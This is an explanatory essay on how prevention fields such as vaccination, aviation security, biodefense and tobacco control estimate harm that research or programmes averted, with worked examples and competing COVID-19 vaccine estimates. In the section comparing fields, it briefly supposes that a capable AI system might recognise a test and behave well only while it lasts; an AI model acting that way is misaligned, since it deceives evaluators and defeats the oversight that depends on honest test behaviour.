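# How prevention-oriented fields evaluate research whose payoff is averted harm

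## What has to be estimated when success means that nothing happens

Prevention research aims to stop some harm from occurring. Vaccination, tobacco control, cybersecurity, biodefense (protection against deliberate releases of disease) and the telescopic search for dangerous asteroids all depend on it. These fields also compete for money with work whose results are easier to see. A surgeon can point to patients who recovered, but when a vaccine works, usually no one can tell the people it protected from those who would have stayed healthy anyway. Evaluators therefore have to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the research.

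In airport security, for example, a year without an attack doesn't show whether the checkpoints prevented one. They may have turned attackers back or deterred them from trying. Perhaps nobody had an attack in mind, and the checkpoints were unnecessary that year. Or perhaps half the scanners were switched off and nobody happened to try. The record would show zero attacks in each case. A long run of years without attacks gives some information about how often attackers try, but a single year gives very little.

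A weak defence can go unnoticed in this way until someone tests it. In *Frustrated Travelers*, his testimony to the US Senate as inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, Roth (2016) reported that his office had run eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. The exact results are secret, but he called the latest ones "troubling and disappointing". At a US House of Representatives hearing, a speaker read out his account of tests in September 2015, which had found "layers of security simply missing".

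### Five terms

Evaluators in every one of these fields work with the same few ideas, though not always under the same names.

- *Counterfactual*: what would have happened without the research, measure or programme that someone is judging. Example: the measles cases that a town would have had last year with no vaccination.
- *Averted burden*: the estimated deaths, illness or losses in the counterfactual, minus those that occurred. Example: the town would have had 400 cases and had 30, so vaccination averted 370.
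- *Attribution*: deciding how much of an averted burden to credit to one cause, such as one line of research. Example: how many of the 370 cases to credit to the laboratory that developed the vaccine, and how many to the clinics that gave it.
- *Base rate*: how often the harmful event occurs in a given population and period. Example: 400 measles cases a year among the town's 20,000 inhabitants before the vaccine.
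- *Proxy measure*: something observable that evaluators count because they cannot count the averted harm itself. Example: the share of the town's children who have had their injections.

The town and its numbers are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on the counterfactual. If *C* is the harm that would have occurred without the programme and *O* is the harm that did occur, the averted burden is *C* − *O*, and only *O* comes from a register. If an evaluator decides that better housing would have reduced cases to 200 without any vaccine, the averted burden falls from 370 to 170, although the recorded cases haven't changed. The problem gets worse the more the programme succeeds, because as *O* approaches zero, the estimate consists almost entirely of *C*, which nobody observed.

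Some critics think that having to estimate what would have happened is a fatal flaw. *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases* criticizes an estimate by Ogden and colleagues of how the pandemic would have gone in Canada under other policies. It objects that the estimate came from a single model, with no sensitivity analysis (reruns with the key assumptions changed). That is a fair complaint, and modellers can fix the problem. The paper also objects that events eventually show whether a forecast was right, while nobody can ever show that a claim about an alternative past is right or wrong. This second objection is too broad, because it would apply equally to any claim that one event caused another. But a model of an uncontrolled epidemic also has implications for towns and countries that acted late, and researchers can check those.

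### From a finding to less harm

A research finding does not prevent anything by itself. Someone has to turn it into a usable measure, such as a vaccine, a software patch or a scanner. People then have to adopt the measure, the measure has to shrink the hazard, and the smaller hazard has to mean less harm. The chain has five links, and what an evaluator can observe changes from one to the next:

1. The finding: a published result, which other researchers can try to reproduce.
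2. The usable measure: its performance in a trial or on a test bench.
3. Adoption: doses given, machines patched, passengers screened.
4. The smaller hazard: sometimes a direct reading, such as infections in a population or the release of a harmful chemical, and sometimes nothing at all.
5. Less harm: only the harm that still occurred. The rest is the subtraction above.

The harm that research averts depends heavily on how many people adopt its results. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would catch a disease without a vaccine, that 60% of the population takes the vaccine, and that it prevents infection in 80% of those who take it. If vaccinated people are as exposed as everyone else, and vaccination does not slow the spread among the unvaccinated, it averts 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 480 cases a year. If only 10% take it, it averts 80, even though it works just as well. Researchers seldom control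 the path from "hard" findings on efficacy to effective programmes, which *Measuring the Effectiveness of Prevention*, an essay on preventive medicine, describes as "a rocky course".

In aviation security, the evidence for different countermeasures stops at different links. *Aviation Security* (2017), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for the US Congress, examined six countermeasures used by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens American air passengers. For matching passengers against watch lists, TSA recorded the percentage of passenger records vetted, which measures adoption, and the number of high-risk passengers identified. For sniffer dogs, it had certification results and covert tests, which belong to the second link. Behaviour detection, in which officers watch passengers for signs of stress,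 fear or deception, lacked support at the first link, because TSA had no valid evidence for most of the signs on its list. Posting more officers to look for those signs would have raised adoption without any demonstrable benefit.

The air marshals, armed officers who travel on selected flights, were the hardest to evaluate. They cost about $800 million in fiscal 2015, and officials described deterrence as one of their main contributions, but TSA had no data on whether they deterred anyone.

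Even a sensible proxy measure can mislead, depending on who does the measuring. In TSA's covert tests, role players tried to get knives, guns or imitation bombs past the screeners. GAO reports that screeners did worse when an independent contractor ran the tests than when local TSA staff ran the same tests at the same airports. The local pass rates for 2015 therefore probably overstated screeners' performance. TSA responded by sending out testing teams from headquarters to compare their results with the local ones.

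Spending is an even worse proxy, because it is not a link in the chain. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism*, a 2007 briefing for members of Congress, gives the amount of money spent as a typical example of a figure that may accompany progress without measuring it. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and had many anecdotes of improvement, but little systematic data for comparing programmes.

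### The preparedness paradox and its converse

When prevention succeeds, little damage follows, and people infer from this that the danger was never serious. This is the preparedness paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterwards", and gives a first-hand example. A critic had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated because the predicted disaster never arrived. One reason it never arrived is that governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to reduce the substances that destroy ozone.

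The year 2000 computer problem is harder to settle. Many programs stored years as two digits, and organisations repaired them in advance to prevent failures at the turn of the century. Very little broke. As Slate recounts, people concluded that the whole thing had been a ruse, but a quiet New Year's Day fits a successful repair as well as it fits an exaggerated threat. To choose between the two, an investigator would need other evidence, such as what unrepaired programs did when engineers set the computers' clocks forward.

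The paradox affects budgets. *How Bad is it?*, a study of opinion during the COVID-19 pandemic, cites earlier research in which voters appeared to give less weight to preparing for a disaster than to responding once it was under way. The study suggests this is partly because people do not know what better preparation would have looked like.

The preparedness paradox, a mistake in reasoning, is easily confused with the similarly named *prevention paradox* of the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, which concerns how benefits are spread. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* summarises Rose's observation that a measure with large benefits for a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

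The converse mistake is to claim any quiet period as a success. *Averting Disaster*, a Quiet Babylon blog post, illustrates this with the old joke about tiger repellent sold in New York City, which must work because there are no tigers there. District Sentinel's *Government Watchdog Questions Value of Post-9/11 Travel Security Measures* (2017) reports that TSA officials responded to GAO's audit with similar reasoning, citing the lack of a major terrorist attack aboard a US airliner as proof that their measures were worth having. The Congressional Research Service had already pointed out that an absence of attacks may mean that terrorists are waiting or have turned to political and economic aims, and that a falling casualty count may coincide with preparations for something far more destructive.

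A subtler way to claim too much is to pick a flattering counterfactual. On April 29, 2020, with nearly 60,000 Americans dead of COVID-19, President Trump compared the toll with a worst-case projection of 2.2 million. By May 26 the toll was over 100,000, and he was comparing it with 1.5 to 2 million. Against a benchmark that large, another 40,000 deaths make little difference to the apparent achievement.

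The sceptic and the official both make the error of inferring the counterfactual from the outcome, the sceptic by setting *C* close to *O* and the official by setting it as high as the audience will accept. One safeguard is to fix the goal and the measure of success before acting. Perl (2006), in *Measuring Progress, or Lack Thereof, in Combating Terrorism*, recalls an old saying about throwing darts and then declaring that wherever they land is the target. Another safeguard is to look for evidence of threats that caused no harm. Most terrorist attempts fail or are foiled, according to Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016), so counting only successful attacks omits foiled plots, which at least show that someone was trying to attack.

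### Four questions

The methods an evaluator can use depend mostly on whether the harmful events are frequent enough to count, whether there is an unprotected case for comparison, whether an adversary adapts, and whether anyone can list the hazards.

The first difficulty is that much of ordinary statistics relies on frequent events. A hospital can compare death rates after surgery because it performs many operations. *The European experience with testing and surveillance during the first phase*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that serious public health emergencies are too rare and too different from one another for statistics of that kind. It adds that so many agencies share the work that it is hard to decide whose performance to measure. *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research* describes how practitioners instead stage simulated emergencies and observe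 the response. Even the basic value of a defence is in doubt when the attacks it guards against have hardly ever occurred. Smole (2014), in *The BioWatch Program*, says that the value of the US network of air samplers for biological agents is difficult to measure until a deliberate release triggers the network.

An unprotected comparison is a group of people, places or years without the preventive measure. Randomized trials provide the best one because chance alone decides who is protected. But it may be too late to run a trial, or nobody may be able to control who receives the measure. Evaluators then use earlier years or neighbouring regions, and have to argue that nothing else important differed. If no such group exists, they have to use a model to estimate what would have happened without the measure.

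Otherwise sound comparisons become unreliable when adversaries adapt. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism. Among the exceptions was evidence that airport metal detectors reduce hijackings, but they may also push attackers towards bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking. An evaluator who counted only hijackings would overstate the detectors' benefit. After the 2017 audit, TSA analysts studied "threat shifting", the way adversaries respond to the countermeasures they perceive. Their work, which ran from 2018 to 2021, examined how changes in visibility or predictability might affect that response. GAO accepted it as an answer to its recommendation on deterrence, although the work did not measure how many attacks were deterred.

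Whether hazards can be listed matters most where events are too rare to count. If people can list the hazards, they can track the share they have found or dealt with, and so measure progress even if no disaster occurs. This works for asteroids because they follow their orbits whether or not anyone is watching. No one can make a comparable list of undiscovered software flaws or unwritten terrorist plans.

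Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, also has averted harm as its central payoff. If it succeeded, a highly capable system would not act against those intentions with disastrous results, but the outcome would look the same if the system had never been dangerous.

| Field | Frequent enough to count? | Unprotected comparison? | Adapting adversary? | Hazards listable? |
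|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Yes, for common diseases | Often: trials, earlier years | No, though germs evolve | Mostly, by disease |
| Tobacco control | Yes | Yes: non-smokers, other places | Partly: sellers adjust | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Yes, but many go unreported | Sometimes, between unlike firms | Yes | Known flaws only |
| Biodefense | No, for attacks | Rarely | Yes | Known agents only |
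| Asteroids | Only small impacts | No | No | Yes, by telescope |
| Advanced AI | Minor failures only | In tests only | Possibly the system itself, and its misusers | No |

Most of these answers are matters of degree, but they sort the fields fairly well. Vaccination and tobacco control have both events and comparisons, so evaluators can attempt the subtraction and argue about *C*. Asteroid surveys have no events or comparisons for large impacts, but they still do well because of their answer in the last column. Cybersecurity has plenty of incidents, but a measure that cut losses last year may do less once attackers learn to get around it. Biodefense evaluators rely largely on proxy measures, namely detectors, drills and readiness scores.

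Advanced AI resembles biodefense in this respect. But unlike anthrax, a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. A good test result could then have several explanations, as an absence of incidents can.

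## Estimating the deaths that vaccines averted

Vaccination is the field in which evaluators come closest to carrying out the subtraction *C* − *O*, partly because health ministries know roughly how many doses they gave. Researchers usually go about it in this order:

1. Choose the no-vaccine scenario. The vaccine disappears, but the researchers have to decide what happens to everything else, such as medical care, nutrition and lockdowns.
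2. Estimate coverage (the share of people who have had the vaccine) and effectiveness (the proportion by which it cuts a person's risk).
3. Calculate infections and deaths with the vaccine and without it.
4. Subtract.
5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs and report the range of results.

For step 3, researchers use either a static model or a transmission model, and the choice can change the answer a great deal.

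### Working backwards from recorded deaths

In a *static model*, the evaluator takes the epidemic as it happened and works backwards from the recorded deaths. Suppose that *D* people would have died without a vaccine, that a share *c* of the population has had it, and that it cuts the risk of death by a proportion *E*. If vaccinated and unvaccinated people would otherwise have run the same risk, the vaccine prevents a share *cE* of the deaths, and the register shows the rest: *O* = *D*(1 − *cE*). Solving for *D* and subtracting *O* gives:

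averted deaths = *O* × *cE* / (1 − *cE*)

For illustration, with 1,000 recorded deaths and 90% coverage, the formula gives about 4,260 averted deaths if the vaccine is 90% effective and about 2,570 if it is 80% effective. Lowering effectiveness by ten percentage points therefore reduces the estimate by 40%. At 30% coverage, the same change reduces it by only about 15%, from 370 to 316. The formula is least stable when a good vaccine has reached nearly everyone, because the evaluator is then dividing by a small number.

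Meslé, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated number of deaths directly averted in people 60 years and older*, applied a version of this formula to COVID-19 in 33 countries in the World Health Organization's European region. They calculated averted deaths week by week, allowing three to four weeks for immunity to develop and for infections to end in death. They assumed that vaccination was 60% effective against death after one dose and 95% effective after the full course. They counted 442,116 registered deaths among people over 60 between December 2020 and November 2021, and estimated that vaccination had averted another 469,186.

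The weekly steps lower the estimate. By the end of the period, 80% of people over 60 had completed the course. Putting that single figure into the formula, with 95% effectiveness, would give about 1.4 million averted deaths (again illustrative), three times the published result. The published number is lower because many people died before most of their age group had been vaccinated.

The assumed vaccine effectiveness mattered even more. When Meslé and colleagues varied it, from 70% to 97.5% for the full course, the estimate of deaths averted ranged from 129,851 to 733,744. Changing the assumed delays made little difference.

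Iceland recorded four COVID-19 deaths among people over 60 in this period, from which the method produced an estimate of 52 averted deaths. None of the four were aged 80 or over, and because the method multiplies recorded deaths, it estimates zero averted deaths for that group. This hardly affects the total for 33 countries, but it means that a static model of this kind cannot detect averted deaths in a group where vaccination prevented every death.

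Meslé and colleagues' estimate also leaves out unvaccinated people who escaped infection because those around them were immune, which is why they call it conservative. The same limit applies to *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons*, which estimates that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths among vaccinated American adults by the end of September 2021, or 58% of the deaths expected without it.

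### Simulating the epidemic

A *transmission model* simulates the spread of the disease. It sorts a population into people who can catch the infection, are incubating it, are infectious, or have recovered, and moves them from one group to the next over time. A vaccine that blocks infection takes people out of the first group, so they can't go on to infect others.

The static formula can greatly underestimate the deaths averted because it leaves out the protection that vaccination gives to people who aren't immune. Suppose that each infected person would infect 1.5 others if nobody were immune, and that vaccination makes 40% of people immune. Each infected person then infects only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak dies out and most of the remaining 60% also avoid infection. An evaluator using the static formula would estimate that vaccination prevented only 40% of the deaths.

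For some diseases, modelling transmission adds nothing. People catch tetanus from contaminated wounds, not from one another, so vaccinating one person does not protect the neighbours. For diseases that do spread between people, a transmission model is better in principle, but it needs many more inputs. Above all, researchers have to specify how people would have behaved without the vaccine.

### Fifty years of childhood vaccination

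In 2024 a team led by the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated the deaths averted by the whole Expanded Programme on Immunization, which WHO launched in 1974 to bring vaccines to children in every country. The team compared history with a scenario in which nobody had received vaccines against 14 diseases since June 1974. It estimated that vaccination had averted 154 million deaths over fifty years, 146 million of them among children under five. Measles vaccination accounted for 93.7 million of the deaths averted, or 61%, followed by vaccination against tetanus (27.9 million), whooping cough (13.2 million) and tuberculosis (10.9 million).

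The total combines 22 models of quite different kinds:

| Diseases | Method |
|---|---|
| Measles, polio | Transmission models, run for 194 countries and all fifty years |
| Hepatitis B, *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, Japanese encephalitis, meningitis A, pneumococcal disease, rotavirus, rubella, yellow fever | Existing models for up to 110 countries from 2000, which the team extended to other countries and earlier years |
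| Diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, tuberculosis | Static models, starting from published estimates of deaths |

Tetanus, whooping cough and tuberculosis together make up 52 million of the averted deaths, so about a third of the headline figure comes from static models. For the diseases in the middle row, the team had to fill large gaps. It estimated results for missing countries using regression on social and economic data, and for missing years by fitting curves that relate the number of people vaccinated to the number of deaths averted. According to the *Report from the World Health Organization’s immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*, the team added nonlinear curves because the benefit of further vaccination sometimes diminishes once coverage is high.

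Better nutrition and health care also reduced deaths from infection over these decades, and an evaluator who chose the no-vaccine scenario carelessly would credit vaccines with that improvement too. Suppose, for illustration, that a million children a year would catch measles without a vaccine, and that the share of infected children who die has fallen from 5% to 1% since 1974. An evaluator who assumes 1974 conditions will count 50,000 deaths averted this year. The right number is 10,000, because children infected this year would have had today's nutrition and health care. The WHO-led team accounted for this by including the observed decline in the risk of dying once infected in its scenario without vaccines.

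To estimate how much vaccines contributed to the fall in infant deaths, the team compared actual infant mortality with another hypothetical scenario, in which it had stayed at its 1974 level. Vaccination accounted for 40% of the difference, and other factors, including better care, accounted for the rest. Vaccination's share was 52% in WHO's African region and 21% in its Western Pacific region.

The estimate of 154 million deaths averted has no usable error range. The team produced intervals but warned against treating them as bounds on the final results, because it could not account for all the uncertainty in the underlying models and inputs. For example, nobody knows exactly how many children were vaccinated in 1976. For poorer countries without records, the team assumed that coverage rose linearly from zero in 1974 to the known figure for 1980.

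WHO also funded the work, and according to the advisory committee's report, the analysis was meant to support advocacy around the programme's anniversary. Both are reasons to examine the team's choices carefully, but some of those choices lowered the estimate. The imaginary world has no smallpox, so the estimate excludes the deaths averted by eradicating it. The team also left out vaccines against influenza, COVID-19 and human papillomavirus (which causes cervical cancer).

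### Two estimates for COVID-19

With COVID-19, two teams of epidemiologists looked at the same vaccines and reached totals that differ by a factor of eight.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used a transmission model of 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each country, they adjusted the rate of transmission until the simulated deaths matched the recorded ones. They then simulated the same epidemic without vaccines, keeping everything else unchanged, and counted the additional deaths as those vaccines had averted. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the first year.

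Many countries fail to record a large share of their COVID-19 deaths, so Watson and colleagues repeated the estimate using *excess deaths*, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in a normal year. The estimate of deaths averted rose to 19.8 million. In low-income countries it rose about ninefold, from 20,000 to 180,000. Many of these countries had no count of excess deaths either, so the team used The Economist's modelled figures.

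Three years later, a team led by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated that the vaccines had averted 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, as Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* reports. The estimate covers deaths up to October 1, 2024. According to HealthDay (2025), 82% of the averted deaths were among people vaccinated before their first infection.

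| | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 8, 2020 to December 8, 2021 | Start of vaccination to October 1, 2024 |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million (reported deaths) or 19.8 million (excess deaths) | 2.5 million |
| Stated range | 13.7 to 15.9 million, or 19.1 to 20.4 million | 1.4 to 4.0 million |
| Doses per averted death | About 385 or 280 | About 5,400 |

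The ranges do not come close to overlapping. Watson and colleagues' interval extends only about 3% on either side of their estimate of 19.8 million deaths averted, yet switching from one set of death records to the other changes that estimate by more than a quarter. Such an interval covers uncertainty about the numbers inside the model, but not the possibility that the scenario is wrong.

Watson and colleagues' own results suggest that two of the possible explanations cover only part of the gap. Their estimate falls from 19.8 million averted deaths to 14.4 million when they use reported deaths. It falls to 15.5 million when they remove indirect protection by simulating vaccines that protect recipients but do not slow the spread. If removing indirect protection reduced the reported-deaths estimate by the same proportion, about 11 million averted deaths would remain, still more than four times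 the Ioannidis figure. His count also covers almost three more years, so the disagreement for 2021 alone is probably even wider.

Most of the gap must therefore come from how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines, how many of them would have died, and how well the vaccines protected them. Watson and colleagues estimate that without vaccines, 31.4 million people would have died of COVID-19 in a single year, or about one in every 200 people in the countries they modelled. That would have required nearly everyone to catch the virus within the year at an average fatality rate of 0.5%, or fewer people to catch it at a higher rate.

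Ioannidis thinks early estimates went wrong because people in 2021 overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, took too little account of how it waned, and relied on less credible fatality rates. He made these criticisms in an interview in *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, which EATG, a European HIV patients' group, republished.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderate disagreements about each one can produce a large disagreement about the total. In a hypothetical example, 100 million older people have been vaccinated, and two teams make different but plausible assumptions. One team assumes that 50% of these people would then catch the virus for the first time, that 2% of those infected would die without the vaccine, and that the vaccine prevents 90% of these deaths. It estimates that the vaccine averted 900,000 deaths. The other team assumes 40%, 1% and 60%,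 and estimates that the vaccine averted 240,000.

Waning probably explains less of the gap for 2021, when most vaccinated people had received their doses within the past year. It matters more for the years that only Ioannidis covers. In those years, many doses also went to people who had already been infected, which helps explain why he estimates so many doses per death averted.

### Criticisms and replies

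The most serious objection to the higher estimate is that, in step 1, Watson and colleagues assume that each country without vaccines would have followed the transmission trend it really had, which includes the reopening that vaccines made possible. In their model, for example, Britain relaxes its restrictions in 2021 although nobody there has been vaccinated. A government would be unlikely to do this while hospitals were filling up, and even if it did, people would probably not go out as usual.

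Watson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but made no adjustment because they saw no reliable way to predict what governments, the public and the virus would have done. That is a fair reason, but without an adjustment, 19.8 million is probably too high as a count of the deaths that vaccines averted.

Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) replied in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, which uses the Watson estimates to calculate what the vaccines were worth. Two of its four authors also worked on the original study. Benjamin and colleagues concede that holding behaviour fixed is a simplification, but argue that it probably understates the benefit, since vaccines let countries choose a better combination of health and economic activity than before. This is a fair point about the value of vaccines, but it doesn't support the count of averted deaths, because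 economic gains such as reopened shops are not averted deaths.

Benjamin and colleagues also defend the higher figures against lower global estimates. They write that most of the lower estimates come from static models that miss vaccines' effect on transmission and don't account for excess deaths. They discuss in particular an estimate of 4.1 million by Sevilla and colleagues, who used regression on reported COVID-19 data. Both criticisms are correct, but Watson and colleagues' own model variants show that indirect protection and incomplete death registers together explain far too little to account for the gap with Ioannidis's estimate.

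The lower estimate has its own weaknesses. Ioannidis and his co-authors had to combine many vaccines, dosing schedules and national policies into a few values for effectiveness, and Awesome Capital (2025) quotes their admission that this can cause "substantial uncertainty and bias". Their total also leaves few averted deaths beyond those in the narrower static estimates. Meslé and colleagues' 469,000 for older Europeans and the 235,000 for American adults add up to about 700,000 before the end of 2021, which would leave only 1.8 million for the rest of the world and for the following three years. That remainder seems small, although it would be larger at the lowest effectiveness that Meslé and colleagues tried.

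Other experts reacted calmly to the lower figure. Monica Gandhi, who wrote the editorial published with it, said in a magazine article republished by EATG that it showed a substantial benefit. According to The Washington Times (2025), Ioannidis presented it as evidence against both the exaggerated claims of vaccine sceptics and the figure of 20 million. The dispute is therefore about how many deaths the vaccines averted, not whether they averted any.

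The size of the estimated benefit still matters to anyone deciding what to fund, especially when it is measured in years of life. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that vaccines gained 353 million life-years in the first year, or about 18 for each averted death. Ioannidis and colleagues report 14.8 million, or about six for each averted death. The two estimates therefore differ 24-fold in life-years, compared with eightfold in deaths. Benjamin and colleagues assumed that everyone saved would have lived as long as the average person of the same age in the same country, which may well be too generous because many of the people whom COVID-19 killed were already ill.

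Benjamin and colleagues find, by one of their methods, that each dollar spent on developing and delivering the vaccines returned about $80. They leave out research from before the pandemic, so the figure does not show how much credit that research deserves. As an illustration, if all the benefits shrank in proportion to the lower life-year count, the return would fall to between $2 and $3, not counting the cost of any doses after 2021. The vaccines would still have been worth buying, but they would compare much less favorably with other uses of the money.

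### Checking the models against something else

Researchers can compare most of the steps in these calculations with evidence.

Randomized trials provide the best available evidence of a vaccine's effectiveness, which is one input to an estimate of deaths averted. But a trial usually includes too few deaths to show how well the vaccine prevents them, and it ends too early to show how protection wanes. It also provides little evidence about transmission in a whole country. Researchers therefore rely on observational studies of effectiveness after the vaccine is in use, as Meslé and colleagues did. A drawback of these studies is that people who choose vaccination may differ from people who don't.

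Surveillance before and after a vaccine's introduction can show whether disease fell when expected. For a disease such as measles, with a long record of regular epidemics, a sudden and lasting fall after vaccination begins is strong evidence. For a new disease that arrives in waves, simple comparisons can mislead. In Meslé and colleagues' data, 97% of people over 60 in England had completed the vaccine course by November 2021, against 20% in Ukraine. Yet England had recorded more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in that age group, 557 against 497. The totals include deaths from before most people were vaccinated, and the two countries may not have recorded deaths equally well, so the comparison doesn't show whether the vaccine worked.

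The estimated share of deaths averted was 68% in England and 6% in Ukraine, but this difference doesn't show that the vaccine works as assumed. Coverage is an input to the calculation, so countries with high coverage will tend to have a higher estimated share either way.

One of the clearest signs of an error in a model is that it can't reproduce events that did happen. Watson and colleagues could not make their model match the excess deaths estimated for recent waves in Iraq and Sudan, because the simulation ran out of people to infect. They suggest that the estimates may have been too high or included deaths from other causes, that infection may have been deadlier there than they assumed, or that the vaccines may have worked less well. The mismatch means that at least one input was wrong for those countries, but it isn't enough to identify which.

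Another check is to give the same problem to several teams. The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, a network of research groups, was set up to do this for vaccines in poorer countries, and the WHO-led team took many of its models from the consortium. In *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens*, 16 independent groups estimated that vaccination had averted 37 million deaths (interval 30 to 48 million) in 98 countries between 2000 and 2019. That interval is proportionally much wider than Watson and colleagues' and probably more realistic.

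The consortium's later estimate, in *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*, was 50 million for the same years. This is 13 million higher than the earlier estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable. The later work covered 14 more countries, used 21 models, and credited each averted death to the year of the vaccination. For example, if a baby vaccinated against hepatitis B in 2010 avoids a fatal liver cancer in 2060, that averted death counts towards 2010.

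Agreement between the groups is limited evidence that their estimates are accurate. The consortium gives them all the same population and coverage figures so that differences between the results reflect differences between the models. If the coverage figures are too high, every group's estimate will be wrong in the same direction, and comparing the estimates will not reveal the error.

Outbreaks after a fall in coverage come closest to a direct test, because they partly recreate conditions without vaccination. Measles is the most useful example. Suppose, for illustration, that one case would infect 15 people if nobody were immune. When 95% of people are immune, each case leads to 0.75 new ones, and outbreaks die out. When 90% are immune, each case leads to 1.5 new ones, and outbreaks grow. A transmission model thus implies that a small fall in coverage can cause a large rise in cases, whereas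 a static model implies a gradual increase.

Events have fitted the first pattern. In 2024 the WHO-led team described a worldwide resurgence of large measles outbreaks after vaccination fell during the pandemic. The team also found that many of its curves fitted local data better when they included community as well as individual protection. Researchers can extend the test by entering a district's measured vaccination coverage into a model before an outbreak ends, then comparing the predicted cases with the final count.

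Outbreaks are a much better test of estimates of averted infections than of averted deaths. Whether a child with measles dies depends heavily on nutrition and medical care, so an outbreak in a rich country does little to help estimate how many children vaccination has saved in a poor one.

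## Estimating the deaths that tobacco control averted

Evaluators of vaccines can start from the number of doses given, but tobacco control has no equivalent unit to count. It combines taxes, warnings, smoking bans, doctors' advice and other measures, and it works only if people who would have smoked do not. The harm from smoking also comes late. *Temporal Trends in Lung Cancer Mortality Across 48 Countries* puts the lag between smoking rates and lung cancer rates at 20 to 25 years, so a teenager who turns down cigarettes today will hardly affect death statistics before the middle of the century.

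The counterfactual is how people would have smoked if nobody had tried to discourage them. An evaluator has to estimate, for example, how many Americans born in 1930 would have started smoking and when they would have quit. Transmission models don't help, because smoking doesn't spread from person to person at a rate that anyone can measure in a laboratory.

### From smoking histories to deaths

The best-known estimate is that tobacco control averted 8.0 million premature deaths in the United States between 1964, when the US Surgeon General's report on smoking and health was published, and 2012. Theodore Holford, a biostatistician at Yale, and six colleagues published the estimate in *JAMA* in January 2014. The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014) outlines the method.

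Holford's team first reconstructed the smoking histories of people born in each year, starting with 1864. It used national surveys from 1965 to 2009, in which people recalled when they had started smoking and when they had quit. A man of 60 could tell an interviewer in 1965 about his habits in the 1920s. But smokers die younger, so the survivors are a biased sample, and anyone who builds such histories has to correct for this. Suppose 60% of the men born in a given year smoked, and half of the smokers but 70% of the others lived to 75. Only 52% of the survivors would be men who had ever smoked.

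The second step was to estimate how many people would have smoked without tobacco control. This depends mainly on the rates at which people of each age start smoking and quit, which *Development of the Counterfactual Smoking Histories* (Holford and Clark, 2012) treats as fundamental inputs. Holford's team projected what these rates would have been if the trends before 1964 had continued, then calculated how many people in each cohort would have been smokers.

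Next came death rates by smoking status. National statistics give the death rate at each age for everyone together, while studies that follow large groups of people show how much likelier smokers are to die than those who never smoked. Combining the two gives:

never-smokers' death rate = national death rate / (*n* + *f* × *F* + *s* × *S*)

Here *n*, *f* and *s* are the shares of people who never smoked, have quit, or still smoke. *F* and *S* are the death rates of former and current smokers as multiples of the never-smokers' rate. In an illustrative age group, 40% never smoked, 20% have quit and 40% still smoke, with *F* at 1.5 and *S* at 2.5. If 17 in every 1,000 die each year, the rate is 10 per 1,000 for never-smokers, 15 for former smokers and 25 for current smokers.

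The last step is to subtract the actual death rate from the rate expected without tobacco control. Suppose that without tobacco control, 30% of this group would never have smoked, 10% would have quit and 60% would still smoke. At the same three death rates, 19.5 in every 1,000 would die each year, so tobacco control averts 2.5 deaths per 1,000 each year. The full estimate adds up these differences across ages and years.

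2 Minute Medicine's *Number of lives saved due to tobacco control continues to rise* (2014) gives a range of 7.4 to 8.3 million for the estimated 8.0 million averted deaths, 4.4 million of which would have occurred before age 65. The team also estimated a gain of 157 million life-years, or 19.6 for each averted death. Smoking still killed about 17.7 million Americans over the period (the university's summary gives 17.6 million). The averted deaths are 31% of the combined 25.7 million, matching the share of premature deaths the team reported as averted.

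That average covers a steep rise, from 11% in the first decade to 48% in 2004–2012. The benefit for lung cancer was similarly delayed. Moolgavkar, Holford and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Reduced Tobacco Smoking on Lung Cancer Mortality*, estimated that less smoking had averted about 796,000 lung cancer deaths between 1975 and 2000. A later estimate using the same approach, extended to 2020, was 3.45 million, so more than three quarters of the benefit came after 2000. An evaluator who judged tobacco control in 1974 by its effect on deaths would have seen very little return on the money spent.

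### How far smoking would have fallen anyway

The most important assumption is how much people would have smoked without tobacco control. In the illustrative age group, 60% would have smoked and 40% do. Suppose half of this difference would have come about anyway, through changing fashions or better schooling. The counterfactual population would then have 50% smokers, 15% former smokers and 35% never-smokers, with a death rate of 18.25 per 1,000. The averted burden would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 deaths per 1,000.

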